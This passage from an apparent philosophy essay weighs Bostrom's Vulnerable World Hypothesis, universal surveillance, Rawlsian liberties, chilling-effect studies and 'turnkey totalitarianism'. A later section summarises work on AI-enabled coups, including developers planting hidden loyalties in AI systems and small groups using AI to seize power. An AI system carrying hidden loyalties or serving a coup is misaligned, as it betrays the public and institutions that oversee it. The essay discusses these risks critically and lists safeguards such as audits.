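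The same formula shows why a modest effect from AI could matter. If each of 100 groups had a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the overall risk would be about 9.5 per cent. Multiplying each group's chance by 1.42, the estimate from the laboratory trial, would raise the overall risk to about 13 per cent. The number of groups and their initial chance of success are invented, and the trial's estimate covers single laboratory tasks, not whole attacks. Still, the calculation supports Bostrom's reply to anyone who relies on the rarity of bad intentions. The reply does not establish that *p* is above zero, and if no small group can make the weapon, more attempts will not raise the risk.

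Defences could also lower *p* again. Bostrom says a vulnerability that opens with a discovery closes when people can afford to stop the weapon from doing unacceptable damage. Governments have started to pay for defences against AI-assisted biology. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, Hindustan Times reports. In the same article, RAND warns that no single safeguard will suffice and recommends layers that include restricted access, screening of precursor materials and detection of misuse. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts have praised with reservations, according to a Science story listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. That round-up also lists a Wired story about Radical Numerics, a start-up that says its model can identify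 both natural and AI-engineered pathogens.

It is too early to know how well any of these efforts work. An attacker needs only one gap, so defenders have to close most of them in every country. But the layers do not all have to be perfect, because an attacker who needs to obtain DNA, equip a laboratory and avoid detection has several chances to fail. Each measure that lowers *p* also weakens the case for watching everybody.

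### The Friendly World Hypothesis

A deeper disagreement is about which capabilities nature allows. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023), a scientist, describes a rough converse of Bostrom's claim, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition continues. Nielsen does not offer it as an exact negation, and he sees a continuum of positions between the two. Both could be true as worded, because Nielsen writes of civilization being extinguished, while a much smaller catastrophe would meet Bostrom's threshold.

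Nielsen implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life but now doubts it. He asks whether there are undiscovered "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions for immense destruction. History gives some reason to worry. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, was sure the atomic bomb would never go off. Before people understood nuclear physics, the idea that two small lumps of metal could destroy a city would have seemed absurd.

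Nielsen accepts that since no one has yet stumbled on a simple recipe of this kind, accidental discovery is unlikely, but he argues that this does not rule out finding one by deliberate search. There are so many possible arrangements of matter that billions of years of chance have explored almost none of them, whereas a person who understands the underlying science can look in the right place. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium, where fire is practically unknown. Its inhabitants would think a world-consuming fire impossible until their chemistry improved, and after that almost anyone could start one. He has not done the detailed calculations for this planet, and the example shows only that such a world is conceivable.

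Nielsen's other examples give the optimist some support. The nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor refused to describe one crude bomb design because he believed it was so simple. Such bombs have stayed out of private hands because plutonium is hard to make and states control it. Nielsen also stresses that a technology's destructive power depends on its surroundings. Whether a germ causes a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems, and fire is less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade. On this view, nobody can answer the question from the laws of physics alone, and societies can make their own world safer.

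Nielsen concedes that the vulnerable world hypothesis is not testable in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. He thinks people's opinions about it depend heavily on their training: a physicist who has seen simple rules produce shocking results finds a recipe for ruin easier to imagine than an economist does. Evidence can still make the hypothesis more or less plausible, but the trials described above bear on only part of it. They measure how well AI teaches novices methods that experts already know. AI could also speed up the deliberate search that Nielsen describes and find a method that no expert knows, a risk that studies of novices cannot measure. Preventive policing would also have trouble stopping someone from using such a method, since officers who do not yet know the recipe cannot tell which purchases or movements to look for.

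## Constant monitoring of every person

Officers who don't know a recipe for ruin can't list the purchases to look for, but they might notice someone doing something strange at a workbench if they could see every workbench. Bostrom imagines a system that would let them, which he calls the High-tech Panopticon. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison in which one unseen guard could watch any inmate. Bostrom uses the system to show what very intensive surveillance might look like, and he does not recommend it.

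### How the system would work

In Bostrom's scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. He chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of all the uses a government could find for the device. The tag has cameras pointing in several directions and continuously sends encrypted video and sound to the cloud. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing in real time, using hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. When something looks suspicious, the software relays the feed to a monitoring station, where an officer watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer through the tag for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. A wearer who carries on after repeated warnings may face arrest or some other penalty.

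People may remove the tag only where other sensors already cover them, which Bostrom expects to include most indoor spaces and motor vehicles. Taking it off at home would therefore give them no privacy. Encrypting messages would not help either, because the cameras would capture what people type and what appears on their screens.

The vignette includes some protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. AI systems and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In a footnote, Bostrom adds a variant in which software anonymizes a suspicious feed and sends it to a kind of jury of 100 randomly chosen citizens. The authorities receive the full version only if at least 10 of them vote to investigate. These measures limit who may look at a recording and when, but the system still records nearly everything.

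Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could plausibly contain a considerable share of Type-1 dangers. The share depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can distinguish them from permitted activities. That distinction is hard to make in biology, because protective and malicious experiments can look the same on camera.

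### The price of watching everyone

Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, the world could monitor its whole population for less than 1 per cent of its GDP. He supposes this price rather than estimating it, and whether the percentage follows depends on how one measures world output. Monitoring the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, when he published the claim, would have cost about $1.08 trillion. That was about 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion). The claim held only at purchasing-power parity, which allows for the lower price of many goods and services in poorer countries. By that measure, world GDP was roughly $135 trillion and the share was 0.8 per cent. World GDP in dollars has since risen, partly through inflation, so at $140 per person the cost would now be about 1 per cent at market rates too.

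Market exchange rates are the better guide for cameras, chips and data storage, which countries buy at world prices, while purchasing-power parity is better for local officers' wages. Neither average reflects how much harder the system would be for poor countries to afford. In a country that produces $1,000 per person a year, it would take 14 per cent of national output, so a worldwide scheme would need rich countries to pay for poor ones.

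Bostrom also thinks the system might save money overall. If it worked as advertised, it could nearly eliminate many crimes and so cut spending on police, courts and prisons. Greater trust between strangers might also bring economic and cultural benefits. The savings could well win votes, but for Rawls they belong to the public good and have no weight against a basic liberty. A liberal defence of the tag therefore has to rest on what it does for the basic liberties.

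### One plotter in a million

The system would have to be extremely accurate to avoid flagging far more innocent people than plotters. Suppose that everyone in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, one person in a million or about 8,000 worldwide, is plotting mass destruction. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of innocent people over a year, it would flag about 8 million of them, or 1,000 for every plotter.

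The false-alarm rate is invented and optimistically low. At 0.1 per cent a year, an innocent person would trigger one false alarm every thousand years on average. Assuming 16 waking hours a day, the software could make only one such mistake in about 5.8 million hours of interpreting ordinary life. The table varies the rate and assumes the software catches every plotter.

| Share of innocent people flagged in a year | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter | Chance that a flagged person is a plotter |
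|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.0001% | 8,000 | 1 | 50% |

Bostrom expects a frightened public to accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Reaching that ratio would require a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, a tenth of the rate in the example. He also mentions a possible policy of imprisoning people whenever unreliable indicators suggest a greater than 1 per cent chance that they will try to destroy a city. A flag that is right once in a thousand times would not meet even that threshold. Officers would first have to clear nine out of ten of the innocent people flagged, and the policy would still imprison the remaining 800,000.

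In the vignette, a flag may lead to nothing worse than a question through the tag. If that were all, the burden on each innocent person would be slight. But the officer has a strong incentive to detain anyone whose explanation leaves him in doubt. A plotter he clears may destroy a city or the whole of civilization, while a wrongful detention harms one person, whom the public may not miss.

Missed plotters are the harder problem. Suppose that all 8,000 make an attempt in the same year, that each slips through independently with probability *m*, and that one success is fatal. The chance that nobody succeeds is (1 − *m*)⁸⁰⁰⁰. To make that chance 99 per cent, *m* must be about 1.3 in a million. If an equally large group tried every year, the chance of getting through 50 years without a success would be only 61 per cent. Engineers can reduce a given classifier's misses only by making it flag more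 people.

The requirement is easier to meet if a plot takes several visible steps. With ten suspicious steps and a 25 per cent chance of missing each, the chance of missing all ten is about one in a million. This assumes that the misses are independent, which is doubtful, because a plotter who knows how to hide one step from the software can probably hide the others. The requirement also depends on how many successful attacks civilization can survive. If devastation took 100 of them, as it might with easy nukes, a miss rate of just under 1 per cent would give the same 99 per cent assurance for the year. Surveillance has to be near-perfect only if a single use of a weapon can end civilization. Bostrom asks for "extremely high reliability" but gives no error rates, and nobody has shown that software interpreting human behaviour can reach one miss in a million.

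### Which liberties the tag touches

Rawls does not list privacy among the basic liberties, but he offers a way to judge how much the tag's effects on the listed liberties matter. He considers a liberty more significant the more people need it, directly or as a protection, to judge their society's institutions and direct their own lives. On that test, it matters little that a camera records someone queuing in a shop, but a good deal that it records people planning a campaign against the government.

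Constant monitoring would most threaten the political liberties and freedom of thought. The state could watch people as they drafted pamphlets against it or leaked evidence of official crimes. Rawls agrees with the legal scholar Vincent Blasi that free speech has great value as a check on government misconduct. If officials could see every meeting between a journalist and a source, they would weaken that check even if they banned no articles.

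The Panopticon would also affect liberty of conscience and freedom of association. Rawls places the internal life of religious associations within the central range of liberty of conscience, and the Panopticon would record confessions and meetings of church elders. The liberty of the person also includes the exclusive use of personal property, because people need some material basis for independence and self-respect. Someone who may not switch off the sensors in his home still owns it but hardly has exclusive use of it. Applying Rawls's view to sensors stretches his words, since he was distinguishing personal belongings from factories, but his reason for protecting belongings fits the case well.

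Under the rule of law, some of the system's powers are easier to justify than others. Rawls notes that the traditional law of attempts required a specific intent to commit the particular offence. An officer who stops a man assembling a bomb can meet that standard, but a government that imprisons someone because indicators give him a 1 per cent chance of attacking cannot, since it has identified neither an act nor an intent. A liberal can therefore reject pre-emptive imprisonment outright without first taking a position on cameras.

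### What people do when they believe someone is watching

How badly the tag would damage freedom of thought and association is partly an empirical question. Researchers call it a chilling effect when people change lawful behaviour because they fear the consequences of being observed. The effect is hard to measure because nobody can know for certain what people would have said or read without surveillance.

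In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the online surveillance programmes of the US National Security Agency. His revelations gave researchers something close to a natural experiment. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) studied monthly traffic to English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose the topics from a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. According to The Washington Times (2016), there were 48 such articles, including those on car bombs, jihad and the Taliban. Penney used an interrupted time series to compare the level and trend of traffic before and after the revelations.

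Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary by the research group where Penney was a fellow, reports that traffic to Wikipedia's terrorism articles fell by nearly 30 per cent after the Snowden revelations, and by more for topics that survey respondents rated as especially sensitive. Traffic to articles about American security forces, a safer topic used for comparison, fell much less, according to The Express Tribune's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds*. This makes a general decline in Wikipedia reading a less likely explanation, but public interest in terrorism could have fallen at the same time. Page views also don't show whether readers gave up on a topic or looked it up elsewhere.

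Other studies found less of an effect. Earlier researchers saw a 5 per cent drop in Google searches for sensitive terms. Sören Preibusch studied Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its user's identity, between May 2013 and January 2014. According to Penney, Preibusch found that people changed their behaviour at once but that the change "faded quickly". Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert ran an experiment on the risk of embarrassing exposure online and found little chilling effect, although their participants had some choice about whether to accept that risk. These results support a real effect on what people look up, but its size and duration are very uncertain.

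Interviews bear more directly on the liberties that Rawls lists. Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023), in *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, report on interviews with 44 people, 32 in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe, who had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected it. All worked to hold their governments to account, as journalists, human rights defenders, civil society leaders or members of opposition parties. They overwhelmingly described censoring themselves. They also described people avoiding anyone they believed the state was watching, and a loss of trust that made it harder for groups to organize. The accounts from the two countries were remarkably similar. Stevens, Fussey and Murray (2023), in *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’*, also emphasize harms beyond privacy in Zimbabwe, but they belong to the same research team, so this is not independent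 confirmation.

The study sampled people whom surveillance was most likely to affect, had no comparison group, and did not count how often each effect occurred. Both governments are known for repressing their opponents, and the surveillance combined digital tools with following people in person. Murray and colleagues do not regard the setting as a limitation. They point to similar findings from Britain and the United States, and suggest that whether a person feels at odds with the state matters most. That is a good reason to expect the same kind of effect in a democracy, but a weaker reason to expect an effect of the same size, since people's fear presumably depends on what the state might do to them.

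A defender of the Panopticon could therefore reply that if the system pursued only mass murderers, everyone else would learn over time that they had nothing to fear. The interviews give some reason to doubt this. Murray and colleagues note that some people hold back because they don't want the state's attention, even if they don't expect punishment. The effect also seems strongest among dissenters, so a survey of the whole population could miss it. And none of these researchers studied people who can never step out of view. Such people might get used to the cameras, as Preibusch's web users apparently got used to the Snowden revelations. Once they stopped noticing the cameras, they might speak freely again, or they might have lost the habit of saying anything they would worry about being recorded.

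### Whether surveillance creates enemies

The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the number of plotters, which the calculation above held fixed, can change. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, because some people embrace its contempt for life and others come out of it hating humanity. He fears a vicious circle in which states strengthen surveillance and policing step by step, society drifts towards totalitarianism, more people become radicals, and the danger that justified the surveillance grows.

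Ćirković's main illustration comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and years later she invites an alien civilization to invade Earth. Her story makes the psychology believable, but it can't show how many real people would follow the same path. Her chief ally in the novel, an American billionaire, turned against humanity through radical environmentalism, though no totalitarian state had embittered him. Ćirković cites scholars of totalitarianism in support but offers no data on actual terrorists.

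False alarms might also embitter the people wrongly flagged. If one in a thousand of the 8 million people wrongly flagged each year joined the plotters, the number of plotters would double in the first year, from 8,000 to 16,000. The one-in-a-thousand rate is a guess, but it illustrates how a small fraction of the wrongly accused could double the threat by joining.

Even so, surveillance could reduce the danger. If it multiplies the number of plotters by *k* and misses a fraction *m* of them, the number who get through is *k* × *m* times the number without surveillance. A system that doubles the plotters and misses half of them leaves that number unchanged, but one that misses only one in a million would cut it by a factor of 100,000 even if it created ten times as many plotters. Ćirković's argument is therefore strongest against systems that miss many plotters, which is probably what any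 state would have in its first years. He accepts in a note that something like the Panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky world.

Surveillance could also do harm by eroding trust in institutions. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that smaller harms from AI, including mass surveillance and the resulting loss of trust, could accumulate until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. She does not estimate how likely this is, but a society that no longer trusts its government would presumably cope worse with any attack that surveillance failed to prevent.

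### Monitoring as regulation

A defender of the tag who accepts Rawls's principles might argue that the tag merely regulates the basic liberties, that it restricts them to save them, or that the danger suspends their priority. In each case, he has to show that the monitoring is necessary, that it applies to everyone equally, and that its justification lasts as long as the monitoring does.

The tag can be defended as a regulation because it forbids no opinion and applies to everybody, as rules of order do in a debate. Rawls accepts regulations that adapt the liberties to the social conditions they need in order to last. He also says that the basic liberties are self-limiting. If everyone had unimpeded access to public places for political speech, it would be so unworkable that everyone's effective freedom would shrink. A defender of the tag could argue that a right to go unobserved is also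 self-limiting, because in a vulnerable world, if everyone has that right, somebody will use it to destroy a city.

The comparison fails because rules of order govern the time, place and means of speech and help people to be heard, whereas the tag monitors the speaker everywhere and at all times. To count as regulation, the tag would have to leave the central range of each liberty intact, so that people would go on criticizing, organizing and worshipping much as before. The Ugandan and Zimbabwean interviews are evidence that they would not, though the interviews come from far harsher conditions than a liberal state would allow.

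To justify constant monitoring as necessary, a defender must show that no considerably less restrictive measure would work as well. Bostrom himself mentions one alternative, keeping weakly suspected people away from the materials and equipment they would need. Ćirković suggests that researchers could map possible technologies in advance so that governments could steer away from the dangerous ones, though nobody knows whether such a map is feasible. Controls on equipment would fail in the easy-nukes world, where the equipment is everywhere, but they have not obviously failed in biology today. The defender therefore has no case yet for tagging the whole population.

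Bostrom describes a cheaper version in which only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tag. This would spare most of the population, but it would also create a class of citizens with fewer liberties, and Rawls requires a state to secure the same scheme of liberties for all. In that respect, a universal tag is easier to defend than a selective one, since ministers, generals and the monitoring officers would have to wear it too. False alarms would still fall unequally. Chemists and virologists would trigger more of them because they routinely handle objects that look suspicious, and so might followers of any faith that the software had learned to associate with violence.

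A regulation needs no end date, so a permanent vulnerability poses no formal problem here, but it would be hard to prove that a permanent system preserves the central range. Rawls wants citizens to be able to develop their moral powers over a complete life. Under a permanent system, children would form their first political and religious beliefs under surveillance, and after two generations nobody would remember forming them any other way. Murray and colleagues warn that such effects may be almost imperceptible in the short term and profound in the long term. Surveys from the system's first few years therefore could not show that the central range had survived.

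### Restricting liberty to save it

If the tag does reach the central range, the defender can argue that it prevents a greater loss to the basic liberties as a whole. Rawls accepts this as a reason for restricting one of them, but his discussion of the history of an American rule on political speech shows how strictly he meant it.

In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes asked whether a speaker's words created a "clear and present danger" of evils that Congress had a right to prevent. Holmes then upheld a ten-year prison sentence for Eugene Debs, a four-time socialist candidate for president, who had attacked the First World War in a speech but had not incited anyone to violence. Rawls thinks the rule was wrong from the start because it made judges ask how dangerous the speech was instead of what role such speech has in a democracy. He imagines a democratic people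 debating whether to give up nuclear weapons unilaterally while facing an armed autocracy. The decision could be extremely dangerous, which is why citizens must be free to discuss it.

Justice Louis Brandeis improved the rule in *Whitney v. California* (1927) by requiring a danger so imminent that no time remained for discussion to avert it. Rawls approves of this requirement but thinks Brandeis counted too many kinds of danger, including serious economic and moral injury to the state. The Supreme Court later dropped the imminence requirement when it adopted Learned Hand's formula in *Dennis*. Rawls's standard, the constitutional crisis, is narrower than any of these because the only evil that counts is the loss of freedom of thought or other basic liberties.

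Rawls trusts free institutions partly because he thinks revolutions do not start easily. The majority in *Gitlow v. New York* (1925) had warned that "a single revolutionary spark may kindle a fire". Rawls answered that a moderately well-governed democracy is not so fragile, because free speech brings grievances into the open before they become dangerous and, as Locke had argued, people do not revolt unless they have suffered serious injustice for some time.

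This answer does not apply to a Type-1 vulnerability. A revolution needs many people, and a government can address most of their grievances. A few hundred people could cause a catastrophe with easy nukes, and one person could do so with a lethal germ. Some members of the apocalyptic residual may have no grievance that anyone could address, and more speech, Brandeis's remedy, will not stop them. A follower of Rawls has to concede that in this case a single spark might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

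He can still question whether the tag is necessary. A government able to build and supervise a tag for every citizen presumably has a working legislature, working courts and a capable civil service, so it can't easily claim that its institutions have stopped functioning. A government whose institutions had collapsed could make that claim, but nobody should trust it with the system. The defender's best reply is that institutions can function well today and yet be unable to preserve themselves without the tag. Rawls's wording allows this argument, provided the government bases it on the specific nature of the present situation. A weapon that people know to work, with ingredients in every kitchen, would plausibly qualify, but a mere probability that someone will discover such a weapon would not.

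Multiplying the liberty that a catastrophe would destroy by the catastrophe's probability would not get around this, since it would be using Hand's formula again, this time to weigh some liberties against others. But Rawls never says how probable a loss must be before a restriction counts as necessary to prevent it, and a state facing a Type-1 danger would need to know.

Equal application matters even more in a crisis, because the restriction exists to save equal liberties. A system that let ministers watch the opposition, but not the reverse, would destroy the political liberties it was supposed to protect.

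This defence of the tag is weakest if the vulnerability is permanent. Rawls writes of a "more or less temporary" suspension of democratic institutions, for the sole purpose of preserving them. Such a suspension could be justified for the years that scientists need to develop a vaccine or a detector. But affordable protection against the weapon may never appear, and in that case the tag would have replaced free institutions instead of preserving them.

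### The end of favorable conditions

The defender can now argue only that an easily made weapon of mass destruction has ended reasonably favorable conditions, so the priority of liberty no longer applies. Rawls bases his belief in a workable scheme of liberties on the historical experience of democracies. No democracy has faced a Type-1 vulnerability, so that experience offers little guidance.

To prove that the conditions for the priority of liberty no longer hold, the defender of constant monitoring would need to show more than a frightened majority, which has lost only the political will to put liberty first. Ruined cities and populations in flight would be much better evidence.

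Even such proof would not let the state restrict liberty as it pleased. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls allows a society in unfavourable conditions to limit equal liberty only as far as necessary to reach a point at which everyone can enjoy it. A poor country building its first courts can meet that requirement because it is moving toward that point. A permanently vulnerable world might never reach it, in which case Rawls's argument would not justify the limits.

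The argument also removes too much protection, because if the priority of liberty lapses, it lapses for every basic liberty, including those that have nothing to do with catching plotters. The defender then needs a separate reason why a state that may record every conversation may not also ban opposition parties or exempt its own officials from wearing the tag. Rawls's guarantee of equal liberties would have supplied that reason, but the defender has already set it aside.

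A further difficulty arises if the tag works. Suppose the bombings stop and people return to the cities, hold elections and worship as they like. Conditions now look reasonably favorable, so the priority of liberty applies again, including to the tag. But if the state removes the tag, the danger returns. The defender can avoid this cycle only by saying that conditions are favorable because of the tag, and that a scheme of liberties that includes it is the fullest such a world can sustain. He may well be right about the easy-nukes world, but he would then be claiming that the central range of each liberty can survive permanent monitoring, which is what he had to prove when he called the tag a regulation.

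## A surveillance system built in advance and kept in reserve

While nobody has found an easy way to destroy a city, a government has no good case for watching everyone all the time. It could still install the cameras, train the software and staff the monitoring stations, but leave the system switched off until somebody discovered a black ball. Bostrom considers this option because he thinks a government that starts building only after the danger appears may finish too late.

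### Hours of warning and years of building

The argument for building a surveillance system in advance is that a state may get too little warning to build one when it is needed. Bostrom expects something like the Panopticon to take many years to build, on top of the time needed to win political support, while the warning could be as short as hours or days. In his example, a leading biology laboratory publishes a result in *Science*, and a week later a blogger seeking page views explains how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction.

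Bostrom doesn't expect fear alone to make governments act quickly. Both Cold War superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could annihilate them, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. The comparison applies better to treaties than to domestic surveillance, because a state doesn't need its rivals' consent to watch its own people. Bostrom observes that states' power to monitor their citizens is growing faster than any trend towards effective global governance. Still, a surveillance system that has to reach every home would take years to build even if nobody opposed it.

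A surveillance system kept in reserve helps only if the government receives a warning. The blog post is a favourable case, because officials can read it as soon as the plotters do. A scientist who works out the recipe alone and means to use it gives nobody a reason to switch the system on. In the easy-nukes world, the loss of the first city would be the warning, and switching the system on might save the others. If a single release of a germ could kill billions, the warning might come only after that release.

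Leaving the system off would also make it hard to trust. The software would have to miss almost no plotters, and engineers couldn't find out whether it met that standard without running it on real people. The officers would need practice too. The system's high cost would add to the pressure to turn it on, since the savings Bostrom hopes for come from using it against ordinary crime. An idle system would save nothing, so every budget review would bring a proposal to use it for something.

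Bostrom concedes that a surveillance system on standby would cause some of the harms of an active one and, in particular, may make oppression more likely. He calls this risk "turnkey totalitarianism".

### Where the phrase came from

A turnkey product is delivered complete, so the buyer only has to turn the key. The worry that a surveillance system could be ready for use in this way dates back to at least 1975. In August of that year, Senator Frank Church, who led an investigation of the American intelligence agencies, said on television that the capacity existed "to make tyranny total in America", according to the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021). Common Dreams (2013) also quotes his warning that if a dictator ever took over, the National Security Agency (NSA) could leave people with "no way to fight back". Church wanted the agencies to work within the law and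 under proper supervision, but he did not ask them to give up the technology.

The word "turnkey" comes from William Binney, a former NSA official. In March 2012, Wired published an article by James Bamford about a data centre the agency was building in Utah. In a passage quoted by the digital-rights group EFF (2012), a former official holds his thumb and forefinger close together and says that the country is "that far from a turnkey totalitarian state". TheBlaze (2012) identifies the official as Binney. He had earlier proposed an automated system for obtaining warrants, so he too had hoped to bring the technology under legal control.

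Edward Snowden used nearly the same words when he revealed himself as the source of the NSA leaks in June 2013. According to the transcript in Popik's *Turnkey Tyranny*, he said that only policy restrains the surveillance state. He predicted that a new leader would one day "flip the switch", citing some unforeseen threat, and that people would by then be unable to resist, which he called "turn-key tyranny". Some commentators credited him with coining the phrase, though Binney had used his version fifteen months earlier.

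The passage that Bostrom quotes dates from the same month but does not contain the word. Julian Sanchez, a fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, wrote it in response to two other libertarians who had defended the NSA's collection of phone records. He imagined compulsory cameras in every home, which the police activate only with a warrant and use for many years while scrupulously obeying the law. He wrote that such an architecture would be difficult to dismantle and "too potent a tool of control" if it fell into the wrong hands. The next day, a columnist recommended the post in Salon under the headline *Turnkey totalitarianism* (2013). Bostrom uses the phrase without citing a source.

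Sanchez's example of cameras closely resembles a surveillance system kept in reserve. He grants that the laws are good, the officials are honest and the record is long and clean, but argues that the cameras shift the balance between the state and its citizens even if nobody complains about how officials currently use them.

### How a safeguard could become a tyranny

A surveillance system kept in reserve has no natural end date. A year without a black ball doesn't prove that none is coming, so the system's supporters can keep asking for another year. Meanwhile it acquires employees, suppliers and a budget, which give people reasons to keep it that are unrelated to the original danger. Even if scientists found a defence against the weapon that had frightened people into building the system, someone could cite another possible weapon as a reason to keep it.

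Over the same years, control of the system would pass to people who had no part in designing it. A country that changes its government every five years will have ten governments in half a century. A later majority can replace the officials the founders chose and rewrite the founders' rules. The new controllers could misuse the system without malice. Sanchez also lists panic and "a misguided confidence in their own ability to secretly judge the public good", and a sincere leader in an emergency could easily suffer from both.

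If the controllers do turn the system on their opponents, they gain an advantage that earlier rulers lacked. In *Will tech help totalitarians?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues that a government falls when people who hold enough of the local military power coordinate a rebellion. He infers that a regime can protect itself by stopping people from telling one another that they would like to rebel. Past regimes did this by controlling schools and newspapers and hiding spies in the population, and they watched their own officials even more closely. With a tag on every neck, a regime could monitor people far more thoroughly, finding a conspiracy while it had only a few members and arresting them before they recruited anyone else.

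By that stage removal is very hard, because the people who want to remove the system have to organize under its surveillance. Removal is also difficult in a country that has stayed democratic, because politicians who dismantle the reserve will be blamed for any later attack, but they will rarely be blamed if they keep it and a coup happens twenty years after they leave office.

The legal scholar Benjamin Wittes thinks that critics of American surveillance exaggerate the danger. In remarks quoted in Techdirt's *Saying That You're Not Concerned Because The NSA Isn't Interested In You*, he accepts that the NSA's capabilities would be "the tools of a police state" in the wrong hands, but he trusts the laws and compliance mechanisms that restrain the agency. Sanchez replied that spying affects even people nobody spies on, because it influences who holds power and which ideas prevail. Wittes's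 contribution to a later debate with Sanchez, Cato Unbound's *Legal Safeguards, Not Disarmament* (2014), also stresses the opposite danger, that the agency might fail to watch people whom the public expects it to watch aggressively.

Many democracies have for generations kept armies that could overthrow the government in a day but have not done so, which gives Wittes's side some support. But the turnkey objection concerns people who are unwilling to obey the law, so merely making it illegal to seize the system adds little. Legal safeguards answer the objection to the extent that they make a seizure slower, more visible or dependent on more people's cooperation.

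A long record of lawful use is weak evidence too. The Cato Institute post points out that officials who misuse secret surveillance also conceal the misuse, which is why many of the abuses Church investigated had stayed hidden for decades.

### Fewer people who can refuse

Older police states needed many people to carry out surveillance. In 1989, East Germany's Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of roughly 16 million, and even more informants. Any of them could leak information, deliberately work slowly or lose faith in the regime. On 9 October 1989, some 70,000 demonstrators marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. The state knew a great deal about its opponents, but this knowledge was of little use when it could not rely on its forces to shoot.

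Automation weakens this protection, and began to do so well before the current AI systems. In Cato Unbound's *Architecture Matters* (2010), Sanchez argues that technical architecture often limits surveillance as much as the law does. He quotes a phone company employee whose team had given the police a web page for requesting the GPS location of customers' phones. The police made 8 million requests in a little over a year, about 20,000 a day, which the team could never have handled by hand. These were requests, not people, and one suspect's phone may account for many of them. Still, the web page removed the unwritten limit that the staff's working hours had placed on surveillance.

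AI could remove similar limits on interpreting camera footage and acting on it. If software did the work of the Panopticon's officers, and drones or robots made the arrests, a ruler would need the loyalty of only a few technicians.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and that AI systems able to replace soldiers and officials would end that dependence. They describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could staff the army and civil service with AI systems that obey him personally. A developer could build hidden loyalties into systems that other institutions then adopt. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan and carry out a coup. They recommend that AI systems in government follow the law rather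 than any individual, that auditors search for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most capable systems.

No coup of this kind has happened, and the argument assumes machines that can do nearly all the work of a state's security forces. Someone deciding today whether to install cameras in every street could reasonably give the risk of such a coup little weight if the cameras were to come down in five years. The risk deserves more weight if the system must be kept in reserve for half a century, because it will still be there if such machines arrive.

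Bostrom acknowledges that the AI police force he imagines, together with robot workers, could let a ruler kill a large part of his own population without provoking revolts or wrecking the economy. He adds that the same technology would weaken the ruler's motive for mass killing, since he could stay in power and grow rich without it. This offers some reassurance about genocide but gives no reason to think tyranny is less likely.

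### How long a tyranny could last

The economist Bryan Caplan examined what has ended totalitarian regimes in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008, edited by Bostrom and Ćirković). In a summary of the chapter for Econlib (2005), he wrote that the best thing one can say about such regimes is that the main ones did not last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao. Caplan concludes that the weak point is succession, because a new leader may not share the old one's zeal. He therefore fears any technology that would solve the succession problem, and he fears world government, which would leave no outside rivals.

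Caplan guesses there is a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. In a later Econlib post (2008), he warns that turning to world government to deal with global catastrophic risks could prepare the way for something worse. He takes the history of totalitarianism as a reason for moderation and inaction, which is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's argument about timing.

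Clare (2024), in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, adds AI to the list of technologies that might make a tyranny last. Clare writes that outside competition, internal resistance and failed successions have limited the life of totalitarian regimes. AI might help a regime overcome all three by giving it a military and economic lead, finding dissenters, and pursuing the founder's aims indefinitely. Clare still thinks it unlikely that one totalitarian power will dominate the whole world. The article, published by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, includes a highly simplified calculation that puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent.

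Both writers admit that these numbers are guesses. The account of what ends tyrannies is better supported, and it counts against Bostrom's full programme. Ubiquitous surveillance would weaken internal resistance, and a global authority strong enough to bind every state would reduce competition from other states. A surveillance system kept in reserve in one country is less dangerous in this respect, because neighbouring countries could still shelter exiles, broadcast news and show its people that they could live differently.

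### A calm project or a panicked one

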